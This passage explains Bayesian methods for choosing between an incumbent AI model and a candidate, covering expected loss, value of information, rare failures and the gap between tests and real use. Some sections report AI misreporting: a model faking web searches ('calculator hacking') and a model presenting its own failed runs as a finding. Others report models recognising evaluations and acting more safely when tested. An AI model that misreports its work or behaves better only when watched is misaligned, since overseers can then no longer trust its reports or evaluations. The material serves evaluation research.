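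Pairing has a larger effect for the two filters. Suppose the candidate catches 14 harmful messages that the incumbent misses, and misses 4 that the incumbent catches. Among the harmless messages, the candidate alone blocks 150 and the incumbent alone blocks 52. At a threshold of 5%, the candidate's probability of superiority is about 87%, compared with 73% if we treat the error rates as independent and keep the same totals.

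### Related questions, repeats and small tests

These calculations assume that the 1,000 questions are unrelated. Suppose instead that they come from 100 conversations with ten questions each. A model that misunderstands a customer's situation will probably get several of that customer's questions wrong. If the score differences between the candidate and the incumbent have a correlation of 0.1 within a conversation, the variance of the lead is 1.9 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.1). The standard error rises to 2.13 points, and the probability of superiority falls to 83%.

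Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of this kind, in which questions came in groups, such as several about one passage of text. They knew the true accuracy in each simulation and counted how often each method's interval contained it. Intervals that ignored the groups contained it too rarely, and intervals with the standard correction for clustering did too on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every sample size.

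Often nobody has recorded which questions are related. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. This made the performance estimates more accurate on tests of how well models resist adversarial prompts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on exactly the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The company needs generalized accuracy because its customers will ask new questions. Repeating the test questions can remove nearly all the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but not about generalized accuracy, because repeats don't add new questions. NIST's *Expanding the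 AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* compares estimates of both for 22 language models and finds wider intervals for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Generalized accuracy is still accuracy on questions like those in the test. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that *HiBayES* and the classical methods implicitly assume that the test data represent actual use.

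The usual formulas for intervals are unreliable on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Beta(21, 1) posterior gives an interval from 84% to 99.9%, which is much more believable. Even with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

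Many companies would also want separate results for each topic, and some topics may have few questions. Luettgau and colleagues deal with this through partial pooling, which moves each topic's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further if the topic has little data. Suppose the candidate is 10 points behind on 50 questions about bereavement but 2 points ahead overall. If the candidate's true lead typically varies by about 3 points between topics, partial pooling moves the estimate for bereavement from −10 to about zero.

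*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with three simpler ones. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different when they weren't. On an agentic benchmark, where models work through tasks in many steps, the pooled model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, the best-known alternative for grouped data. But partial pooling shrinks real differences along with the noise. The candidate may really be bad at bereavement questions, and pooling would then understate that weakness. A topic where mistakes are especially harmful deserves a larger sample of its own.

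#### The choice of prior

A uniform prior on the candidate's lead treats a 40-point lead as just as plausible as a 2-point lead. Bowyer and colleagues put uniform priors on accuracy because they want the error bars to depend only on the benchmark results. Luettgau and colleagues think a uniform prior is often hard to defend, since evaluators usually know how earlier models from the same developer performed. They recommend mildly informative priors and point out that critics can inspect a stated assumption.

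Suppose most of the company's past upgrades changed the score by less than 4 points in either direction. The team might then use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Combining this prior with the paired results lowers the candidate's average lead from 2.0 to 1.25 points and its probability of superiority from 90% to 85%. A prior centred on zero can shrink the lead but can't reverse it. If the prior had the same spread, the incumbent would come out ahead after this test only if the team had expected the candidate to be more than 3.3 points worse, and few teams would test a model they expected to be that much worse.

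The prior matters more if the team has tried several candidates. Suppose eight candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and each lead has a standard error of 1.55 points. The best of the eight will appear to lead by about 1.6 points on average through luck alone. A prior concentrated on small differences shrinks that lead, whereas a flat prior leaves it unchanged.

### Calculating the expected loss

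Let U(a) be the net benefit of action a in one possible state of affairs, and let max U be the net benefit of whichever action is best in that state. The expected loss of a is then

EL(a) = E[max U − U(a)] = E[max U] − E[U(a)]

The term E[max U] is the same for every action. The action with the smallest expected loss must therefore be the one with the highest expected net benefit, however many actions there are. When the team compares switching with keeping the incumbent, E[max U] cancels out:

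EL(keep) − EL(switch) = E[U(switch)] − E[U(keep)]

The right-hand side is the candidate's average lead.

If the posterior for the lead is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected losses are

EL(switch) = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

EL(keep) = EL(switch) + m

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to the left of a point under it. In the company's paired test, m is 2.0 and s is 1.55, so m/s is 1.29. The expected loss of switching is 1.55 × 0.173 − 2.0 × 0.098, or about 0.07 points. The expected loss of keeping the incumbent is about 2.07 points.

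The table applies the same formulas to the other versions of the test.

| Version of the 1,000-question test | Average lead | Standard deviation | Probability of superiority | EL(switch) | EL(keep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 2.0 | 1.72 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Same questions | 2.0 | 1.55 | 90% | 0.07 | 2.07 |
| Same questions, models rarely disagree | 2.0 | 0.77 | 99.5% | 0.001 | 2.00 |
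| Same questions, ten per conversation | 2.0 | 2.13 | 83% | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| Same questions, prior centred on zero | 1.25 | 1.22 | 85% | 0.10 | 1.35 |

The candidate is ahead in every row, so a team that cares only about the average would switch in every case. But the expected loss of switching is nearly three times as high when the questions come in conversations of ten as when they are unrelated. An analyst who overlooked this grouping would still make the right choice but would badly underestimate the value of another test.

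Over a million questions, switching after the paired test has an expected loss of about 717 correct answers, compared with 20,717 for keeping the incumbent. The candidate has a 90% probability of being better, in which case switching loses nothing. If the candidate is worse, switching loses about 7,300 correct answers per million questions on average.

Expected loss is calculated the same way for both systems. If the results were reversed, with the incumbent 2 points ahead, switching would have an expected loss of 2.07 points and keeping the incumbent 0.07. A team that switches only after a significant result would keep the incumbent on the actual results, where the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.20, even though keeping it has the much larger expected loss. The incumbent may well have advantages, such as a long record in use or staff who know its quirks. A team using expected loss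 has to include these explicitly, as data, as part of the prior or as a cost of switching.

#### The value of perfect information

A team that knew the true state would always take the best action and would get E[max U] on average. Without that knowledge, the most it can get on average is the highest E[U(a)]. The difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It is also the expected loss of the action that looks best on present evidence, which is about 0.07 points for the company.

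*Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) gives the general definition of the EVPI, which goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer, and notes that it is an upper limit on the expected gain from any new information. The company could therefore expect to gain at most 717 correct answers per million questions from further testing, even if the test were perfect. A real test would gain less because it would leave some uncertainty.

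The definition of EVPI covers estimation as well as choice. If an analyst only wants to report a number, and the loss is the square of the error, the EVPI is the variance of the posterior, so it makes sense to continue testing until the interval is narrow. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software that ends a test once the credible interval is narrower than a set width. For a team choosing between two systems, the expected loss also depends on the size of the lead. If one system leads by 20 points, the expected loss is almost zero even with quite wide intervals, but if the lead is tiny, narrow intervals may still leave the team unsure which system is better.

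### The heart attack study

Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculated expected losses directly from patient data, without a formula for the posterior. They fitted a heart attack model to patients outside the United States in GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs, and tested it on 500 of the trial's American patients. The threshold for more aggressive treatment was a 2% risk of death, so one missed case counted as much as 49 unnecessary treatments.

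Using the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for giving everyone the aggressive treatment. The difference of 0.0020 amounts to two more correctly treated patients per thousand decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0050 to +0.0055.

The researchers used the bootstrap to get a posterior. They drew 500 patients at random from their 500, with replacement, so some patients appeared several times and others not at all. They recalculated the net benefits on this sample and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. Each repetition serves as one draw from the posterior under a prior that adds almost no information. The comparison is paired because both strategies are evaluated on the same patients in every draw.

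In the first draw, using the model had a net benefit of 0.0830 and treating everyone 0.0801, so a doctor who used the model would lose nothing. In the second, the figures were 0.0936 and 0.1010, so the doctor would lose 0.0074. Across all draws, the model averaged 0.0694 and treating everyone 0.0674, while the best strategy in each draw averaged 0.0699. The expected loss was therefore 0.0005 for using the model, 0.0025 for treating everyone and 0.0699 for treating nobody.

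The EVPI is the smallest of these expected losses, 0.0005. Across the United States, that represents 400 correctly treated patients a year, equivalent to 19,600 unnecessary treatments. The 400 is also an average. Using the model has a 75.9% probability of losing nothing, but if treating everyone is better, it would lose the equivalent of roughly 1,700 correctly treated patients a year.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also compare the EVPI with the model's expected gain over the next best strategy. In their study, perfect information would add 25% to that gain. When they used the full American sample of 23,034 patients, the EVPI at the 2% threshold fell to zero. In the company's paired test, perfect information would add less than 4% to the expected gain.

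Yearly totals suit a treatment guideline, which may stay in use for many years, but the company might replace its model again after six months. In that case, it should count only the questions it expects customers to ask in those six months.

### Expected loss curves

The expected loss of each option, like its net benefit, depends on the exchange rate between benefits and harms. An expected loss curve plots an option's expected loss over a range of exchange rates. At each rate, the option with the lowest curve is the best choice on present evidence, and the height of that curve is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). *"Time Traveling Is Just Too Dangerous" but Some Methods Are Worth Revisiting* (2019) argues for wider use of these curves in health economics, where the exchange rate is usually what a health system would pay for a unit of health. Its case study compares six strategies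 for testing and treating patients with mild cognitive impairment.

The table gives points on the curves for the two content filters, calculated from the paired counts with a flat prior and the normal approximation. Losses are measured in harmful messages caught per 10,000 messages.

| Threshold | Probability that the candidate is better | EL(switch) | EL(keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 0.05 | 8.05 |
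| 5% | 87% | 0.28 | 5.12 |
| 9.3% | 50% | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 10% | 42% | 2.29 | 1.40 |
| 20% | less than 1% | 14.51 | 0.01 |

The curves cross at 9.3%, where the two filters have the same average net benefit. More testing would be most valuable near this point. If managers agree only that the threshold lies between 5% and 10%, the expected loss from keeping the incumbent can be as high as 5.12, but the expected loss from switching is never above 2.29. Managers who want to limit the damage from a wrong threshold therefore have a reason to switch, although this reason doesn't apply to anyone who is sure that the threshold is 10%.

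Health economists more often plot the probability that each option is best. Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, show how this can mislead when there are many options. They compared 37 strategies for breast cancer screening. One of the strategies with the highest average net benefit at some exchange rates had a probability below 20% of being best. The probability was low because it was split among many strategies that were almost the same. The second-best option had an expected loss at most €250 higher.

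The same thing could easily happen with AI systems, because a developer may offer several versions of one model. Suppose a candidate has a 60% probability of being better than the incumbent. If the team adds a second, nearly identical version, each version may have a 30% probability of being the best of the three. The incumbent would then have the highest probability of being the best, 40%, although it has not changed and the expected loss of each choice has hardly changed.

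Wolff and colleagues propose a heat map that combines each option's expected loss with its probability of being best, since decision makers often want both.

### What a small EVPI can mean

An EVPI close to zero may mean that the team is nearly certain which option is best. At a threshold of 20%, the incumbent filter is almost certainly better, and perfect information would be worth only 0.01 catches per 10,000 messages.

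A low EVPI may also mean that the choice hardly matters. Suppose a team is comparing two models so similar that the candidate leads by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The candidate has only a 69% probability of being better, but the EVPI is 0.02 points, lower than in the company's paired test, where the probability was 90%. More testing would be of little use to either this team or the platform, but they should treat their decisions differently. The platform would lose an average of 14.51 catches per 10,000 messages by choosing the wrong filter. The team would have an expected loss of only 0.07 points if it chose the model that is slightly behind, so it could reasonably pick the cheaper one.

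Too little data can also make the estimated EVPI wrongly small. In the heart attack data, only 13% of the 500 patients had a predicted risk below 1%, and none of them died. With samples of 500 or fewer and a threshold of 1%, the bootstrap often gave an EVPI of exactly zero and a 100% probability that the model was best. The average EVPI rose when Sadatsafavi and colleagues increased the sample from 250 to 500, although more data should normally reduce it. Cruz and Korthauer found that an informative prior removed this problem.

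An AI team could make the same error with a short test. Suppose that, on 30 expensive tasks, the candidate succeeds on three that the incumbent fails, and the incumbent succeeds on none that the candidate fails. The incumbent can't come out ahead in any resample of those tasks, so the bootstrap estimate of the expected loss of switching is zero. With a flat prior on the four possible outcomes for each task, the incumbent still has a 6% probability of being better, and the expected loss of switching is about 0.2 percentage points. That is nearly three times the expected loss in the company's paired test, even though the candidate was less likely to be better there.

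## What the tests cannot show: rare severe failures and the gap between tests and use

The expected losses calculated so far allow only for sampling error, the chance that another 1,000 questions from the same source, graded in the same way, would have given a different result. The candidate could still turn out worse than expected for other reasons. Some failures are too rare to turn up in a test of this size. Customers' requests may differ from the test questions. The graders may miss mistakes, or measure something other than what the company needs.

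The company knows more about the incumbent on all these points because it has seen only that model in use. The candidate's posterior should therefore be wider, even if the company ran the same test on both.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose the incumbent has answered a million questions and failed severely on 100 of them, for example by disclosing another customer's details, a rate of about 1 in 10,000. The candidate had no severe failures on its 1,000 test questions, but this is weak evidence that it is safe. A model as dangerous as the incumbent would have no severe failures on such a test 90% of the time, and a model ten times as dangerous would have none 37% of the time.

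With a uniform prior on the candidate's severe-failure rate, the posterior after 1,000 tests with no severe failures is Beta(1, 1,001). Its mean is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the incumbent's rate. The 95% interval is 25 to about 3,700 severe failures per million answers, compared with 82 to 122 for the incumbent.

The candidate still has its two-point lead in correct answers. Let w be the severity weight, the number of ordinary failures that one severe failure counts as. The lead disappears when the candidate's expected rate of severe failures reaches

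r* = 0.0001 + 0.02/w

where 0.0001 is the incumbent's rate and 0.02 is the lead. With the uniform prior, this happens once a severe failure counts as about 22 ordinary ones.

A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives more weight to rates close to zero. It puts the candidate's mean rate at about 1 in 2,000, and the candidate keeps its lead until a severe failure counts as about 50 ordinary ones. The team could also assume that the candidate probably resembles the incumbent, and use a prior worth 10,000 tasks at the incumbent's rate, Beta(1, 9,999). After the clean test, the candidate's mean rate is then 1 in 11,000, slightly below the incumbent's 1 in 10,000, so the candidate keeps its lead however heavily severe failures are weighted.

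The table gives the results, with leads and losses in points, if the managers count a severe failure as 100 ordinary ones. The calculation treats the incumbent's rate as known and the candidate's lead in correct answers as independent of its severe-failure rate.

| Prior on the candidate's severe-failure rate | Weight at which the lead disappears | Average lead at a weight of 100 | Probability of superiority | EL(switch) | EL(keep) |
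|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 22 | −7.0 | 25% | 7.48 | 0.50 |
| Jeffreys | 50 | −2.0 | 53% | 3.26 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 tasks at the incumbent's rate | none | +2.1 | 88% | 0.12 | 2.22 |

The test results are the same in every row, but the best choice depends on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, the candidate is more likely than not to be better, yet the team should keep the incumbent because the possible losses from switching are larger than those from keeping it.

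Each of these priors has a problem. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both have a mean of one half, so before any testing they imply that the next answer is as likely as not to be a severe failure. Nobody would consider deploying a model they believed that about. If the team ignored the incumbent's record and tested it as a new model, the uniform prior and a clean test would make it look ten times as dangerous as it is. The prior based on the incumbent carries ten times as much information as the test, and all of it comes from the assumption that the two models are alike. With that prior, one answer without a severe failure would make the candidate look safer than the incumbent.

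More testing can reduce the influence of the prior. With the uniform prior and a weight of 100, the candidate keeps its lead if its expected rate of severe failures is below 3 in 10,000. Reaching that rate takes about 3,300 tests without a severe failure. Even a candidate as safe as the incumbent would have a 28% chance of at least one severe failure in that many tests. After one failure, the team would need about 6,700 tests in total.

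The incumbent's record may also be incomplete, because it contains only the failures that somebody noticed. If customers and staff noticed half of the failures, the true rate is 2 in 10,000. The weight at which the new system's lead disappears under the uniform prior then rises from 22 to 25, so ignoring unreported failures makes a team slightly too reluctant to switch.

#### Getting more out of each test question

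A model that answers a test question safely once may answer it harmfully another time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability, p, that each query would produce a harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be.

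In tests on Claude models from 2024, 86% of the misuse forecasts made from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries. This is impressive for an estimate of something that may not have happened in the test at all, but the incumbent's rate and the candidate's mean rate under the uniform prior also differ by a factor of ten. The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source.

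*Importance sampling* is another way to study rare outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version that alters a model's internal activity to make harmful outputs more common, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would produce them. A company that rents its model through an interface usually can't alter the model this way, so it would have to ask the developer to do it.

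### Tasks and users unlike those in the test

The company's test uses real questions from past customers, which is probably better than using a public benchmark. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well a similar approach works for OpenAI's models. They took ChatGPT users' conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. They then ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

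Replaying conversations was a good way to predict whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, while OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven.

The actual rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This gives some support for centring the prior on the old model's rate, at least when both models come from the same developer.

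The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages then came from the right period and model, so any remaining difference from real use had to come from the test environment, such as tools that didn't work as they do in ChatGPT. The environment explained most of the largest errors. Without its differences from real use, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

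The company should therefore test both models with the same instructions, tools and account database they would have when deployed. These conditions can matter more than the choice of model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful set of tools but 63% with the benchmark's standard set.

Even a realistic test environment can miss changes in what customers ask. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that replaying old work leaves out requests the system turned away before recording them, and that changing the model can alter the kinds of tasks people submit. Suppose customers have learned that the current assistant can't explain a mortgage statement, so they phone instead. If they hear that the new assistant is better, they may start asking it about mortgages, and the old conversations contain almost no evidence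 about how well it will answer.

Outside evaluators have a harder task because they can't see a developer's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were wrong by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the types of misbehaviour most closely tied to agentic tasks than for others. In a similar exercise, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, and were right in 64% of cases. A company choosing between two models using someone else's test questions may do little better than that.

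Replay also needs a very large sample to detect the rarest failures. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure must occur in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

Developers at the bank Nubank test new versions of customer-service agents on simulated customers to weed out bad ones early, but they base deployment decisions on results with real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and that the simulations have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration.

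### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and they may behave better as a result. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seems to have recognized most of the tests by their format. Many had exam-style questions, for example, or asked for a file called "solution.py".

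Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming and cheating, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures of test recognition. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model acts differently in it, but an automatic monitor judged that such thoughts had affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations.

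If both models improve by the same amount when they recognise a test, the candidate's lead is unaffected. The comparison is biased if the candidate recognises tests more often than the incumbent does, or changes its behaviour more when it does. Suppose the team writes 1,000 questions that try to trick the candidate into disclosing customers' details, and the candidate recognises 90% of them as tests and is always careful when it does. If it discloses nothing, only the 100 or so questions it did not recognise are evidence of how it will behave in use. With the uniform prior, its expected rate of severe failures is then about 1 in 100, and its two-point lead disappears once a severe failure counts as two ordinary ones.

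### Graders and measures that miss what matters

The candidate's lead could also come from grading errors. Suppose an automatic grader accepts every correct answer, but also accepts 5% of the incumbent's wrong answers and 15% of the candidate's, perhaps because the candidate's mistakes are better written. If both models are right 80% of the time, the grader will score the incumbent at 81% and the candidate at 83%. A larger test with the same grader would make the team more confident in this false lead.

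If the grader detects only half of severe failures, 1,000 clean tests provide about as much evidence as 500 would with a perfect grader. Under the uniform prior, the candidate's lead then disappears at a weight of about 11 instead of 22.

Some failures are harder than others to detect without seeing the model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from their automatic grader, the average error of their forecasts for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for cases in which the model concealed its uncertainty. Most companies that buy access to a model can't see its full reasoning either.

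The team can have people check a random sample of the automatic grades for each model separately, because an overall agreement rate can hide the difference in leniency that produced the false lead.

#### Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks with real work

Even accurate grades are of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of an index that the research group Epoch AI publishes, which combines many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. The results were graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six models met the standard on any task. The models also rated their own output above better work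 by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade a comparison that includes its own work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a tie in an earlier round, with 65% for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. These models were also close on the index, with scores of 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A near-tie on the index therefore went with a near-tie on real work in one month and a 17-point gap in the next. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

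Hong and colleagues give an example of a mistake that a simple automatic grader could easily miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

The models rank differently on another set of real-work tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, although it calls the model bad at software engineering. A buyer should give more weight to whichever test is closer to its own work.

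Epoch's percentages give partial credit, but Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts a freelance project as a success only if human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5 reached that standard on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. If the company's staff redo every imperfect answer from scratch, it should also use a pass-or-fail measure.

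### Allowing for the gap in the calculation

#### A discrepancy term

Statisticians who compare computer simulations with real measurements often add a discrepancy term to the posterior. For the company, this means writing

lead in use = lead in the test + d

where d is the unknown change in the lead between the test and real use. Suppose d has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The candidate's average lead is still 2.0 points, but the standard deviation rises from 1.55 to 3.38, and the probability of superiority falls from 90% to 72%. The expected loss of switching rises from 0.07 to 0.58 points.

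More test questions of the same kind would reduce this loss only a little. Even if a test with unlimited questions confirmed that the lead was exactly 2.0 points, switching would still have an expected loss of 0.45 points. The remaining uncertainty is about real use, so the team needs evidence from real use to reduce it.

A discrepancy between tests and use with a mean of zero widens the posterior but can't change which model is ahead on average. The mean matters if the team has reason to expect a bias. For example, if the candidate's developer trained it heavily on questions like those in the tests, the team might expect its lead to shrink by 2 points in use, which would eliminate the lead. The team can't determine the mean or standard deviation of the discrepancy from the test results.

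#### A prior from past gaps

Past upgrades are the most obvious source for these numbers. If the company recorded each new model's lead in testing and later in use, the average difference between the two leads is an estimate of the mean of d, and how much that difference varies between upgrades is an estimate of its spread.

The same approach works for severe failures, using changes in their rate from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues report the rates of nine types of disallowed content before and after three releases, which gives 27 comparisons. The rate at least doubled in six of them and at least halved in two. Suppose the company treats each of the 27 ratios as equally likely for its own candidate. Before the test, the candidate's expected rate of severe failures is about 2.0 times the incumbent's. The 1,000 clean tests make the largest increases less plausible and lower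 the expected rate to about 1.4 times the incumbent's. This prior is much more favourable to the candidate than the uniform or Jeffreys prior, but the candidate's two-point lead still disappears once a severe failure counts as about 470 ordinary ones.

The 27 ratios are still a weak basis for a prior. They all come from one developer, and the nine types of content may rise and fall together. The largest increase, an 18-fold rise in extremist content, started from a rate of about one in a million replies, so a few cases could account for it. Disclosing a customer's details may also follow a different pattern from any of these types.

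Williams and colleagues had a similar shortage of data when they tried to convert scores on OpenAI's standard test into real rates. For each type of content, they fitted a line with two unknowns to results from only three earlier models. The replay forecasts were closer to the real rate in six of nine categories. Most companies will have few past upgrades, and these will be a biased sample because a company never finds out how the candidates it rejected would have performed in use.

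#### Sensitivity analysis and the point where the decision flips

The team can repeat the calculation with several priors instead of defending a single one, and use the formula for r* to report where the decision changes. At a weight of 100, the company should switch unless it expects the candidate to have severe failures more than three times as often as the incumbent. The limit is about ten times the incumbent's rate at a weight of 22, and 1.2 times at a weight of 1,000.

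These figures describe the team's view after the test, but the team can also report the corresponding view before it. For a prior worth 10,000 tasks and a weight of 100, the decision flips if the prior rate is 3.3 times the incumbent's. Managers can discuss that number and compare it with past experience without knowing what a beta distribution is. In four of the 27 comparisons from OpenAI, the rate rose by at least that factor.

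The flip point depends on the other assumptions. If the managers expect the candidate's lead to be only one point in use, the limit at a weight of 100 falls from three times the incumbent's rate to twice. The team should vary the lead, the weight and the prior together, because an assumption that doesn't change the decision on its own may change it when combined with another. If plausible values fall on both sides of the flip point, the team can't settle the choice through sensitivity analysis, but it may learn more from a limited release.

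#### Failures that nobody has listed

A team can choose a weight and a prior only for failures it has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a list based on earlier models would not have included it. Williams and colleagues found that an automatic audit of the replayed conversations would have revealed the problem before release, but they note that calculator hacking was relatively common.

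*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If four kinds of failure each appeared once in the company's 1,000 tests, the estimated probability of a new kind on the next question would be 0.4%. Li and colleagues use a different method, whose limit remains valid even if the team checks it after every test. On records of real coding agents, they obtained tighter limits than those based on Good–Turing. They also extend the method to test questions drawn from a different mix of tasks and to imperfect automatic graders.

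The limit applies to how often new kinds of failure occur, not to how severe they are. If new failures had a probability of 0.4% and each counted as five ordinary ones, they would cancel the candidate's two-point lead, assuming the incumbent had no unknown failures of its own.

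## Should uncertainty change the choice?

The candidate may be better on average and still have a fair chance of being worse, even after a team has widened its posterior to account for every doubt it can quantify. In the company's paired test, that chance is 10%. Some statisticians think that probability should not affect which system the company uses today. Others would keep a system already in use until the evidence against it is stronger.

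### The risk-neutral argument

A risk-neutral decision maker chooses the option with the highest expected net benefit, whatever the spread of possible outcomes. Claxton defended this rule for health services, and *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) summarises his reasons. A health service can't put off the choice, because it has to give its patients one treatment or another. Choosing the worse treatment does the same damage whether it is the old one or the new one, so the service has no reason to favour current practice. Rejecting a new treatment because its advantage isn't statistically significant therefore exposes patients to unnecessary harm.

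A p-value is also an odd basis for a choice. Analysts calculate it assuming the two treatments are equally good. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* points out that, in that case, choosing either one has no bad consequences. But an insignificant result doesn't rule out a large difference.

Vickers and colleagues don't think the size of the difference matters either. If their statistician's two buses are otherwise alike, a lead of half a percentage point is reason enough to take the more punctual one.

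Their medical example shows how much can be lost by demanding statistical significance. All the men in it would have a prostate biopsy under current practice, and 25% have a high-grade cancer. A model tested on 600 of these men has a net benefit of 0.1674 at a threshold of 10%, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing nine men in a hundred an unnecessary biopsy without missing any more cancers. But the 95% interval around the model's net benefit includes the figure for biopsying everyone with 600 men and even with 5,000, and excludes it only when the sample reaches 20,000.

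That comparison is too strict, as Vickers and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores the correlation between the two net benefits. Testing the difference directly gives p = 0.058. To have a reasonable chance of a significant result, researchers would need four or five times as many men at the 10% threshold and about 12,000 at the 7.5% threshold. With a flat prior, the model has a 97% probability of being better based on the original 600 men.

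Vickers and colleagues use three hypothetical models, all of which lead on average, to illustrate how uncertainty should guide research. The interval for the first model's lead is entirely above zero, the second's extends trivially below zero, and the third's includes substantial harm. They would recommend using all three now, because the next patient can't wait for more research, and would ask for more data only on the third. They also distrust routine calls for more research, which have helped delay action on tobacco and pollution.

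Their position still allows some caution. They would use significance tests to decide which drugs to include in a decision analysis. They also accept that a hospital might reasonably decline a model with the higher net benefit if its predictors were implausible, nobody had replicated the result, or the model would be hard to fit into daily work. An AI team can include most of these concerns in the calculation, through the prior or the loss function.

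Not all of Claxton's premises hold for the company. It has to choose a model for today, but one of the two possible mistakes may be worse if it is harder to undo, and the company may be able to switch later with better evidence.

### The ovarian cancer example

Cruz and Korthauer use ADNEX to show why a risk-averse hospital might wait, though they don't aim to settle the debate about risk neutrality. They compare ADNEX with a hypothetical test already in use, which has 81% sensitivity and 88% specificity. At a threshold of 41%, the net benefit of ADNEX is higher by 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.019.

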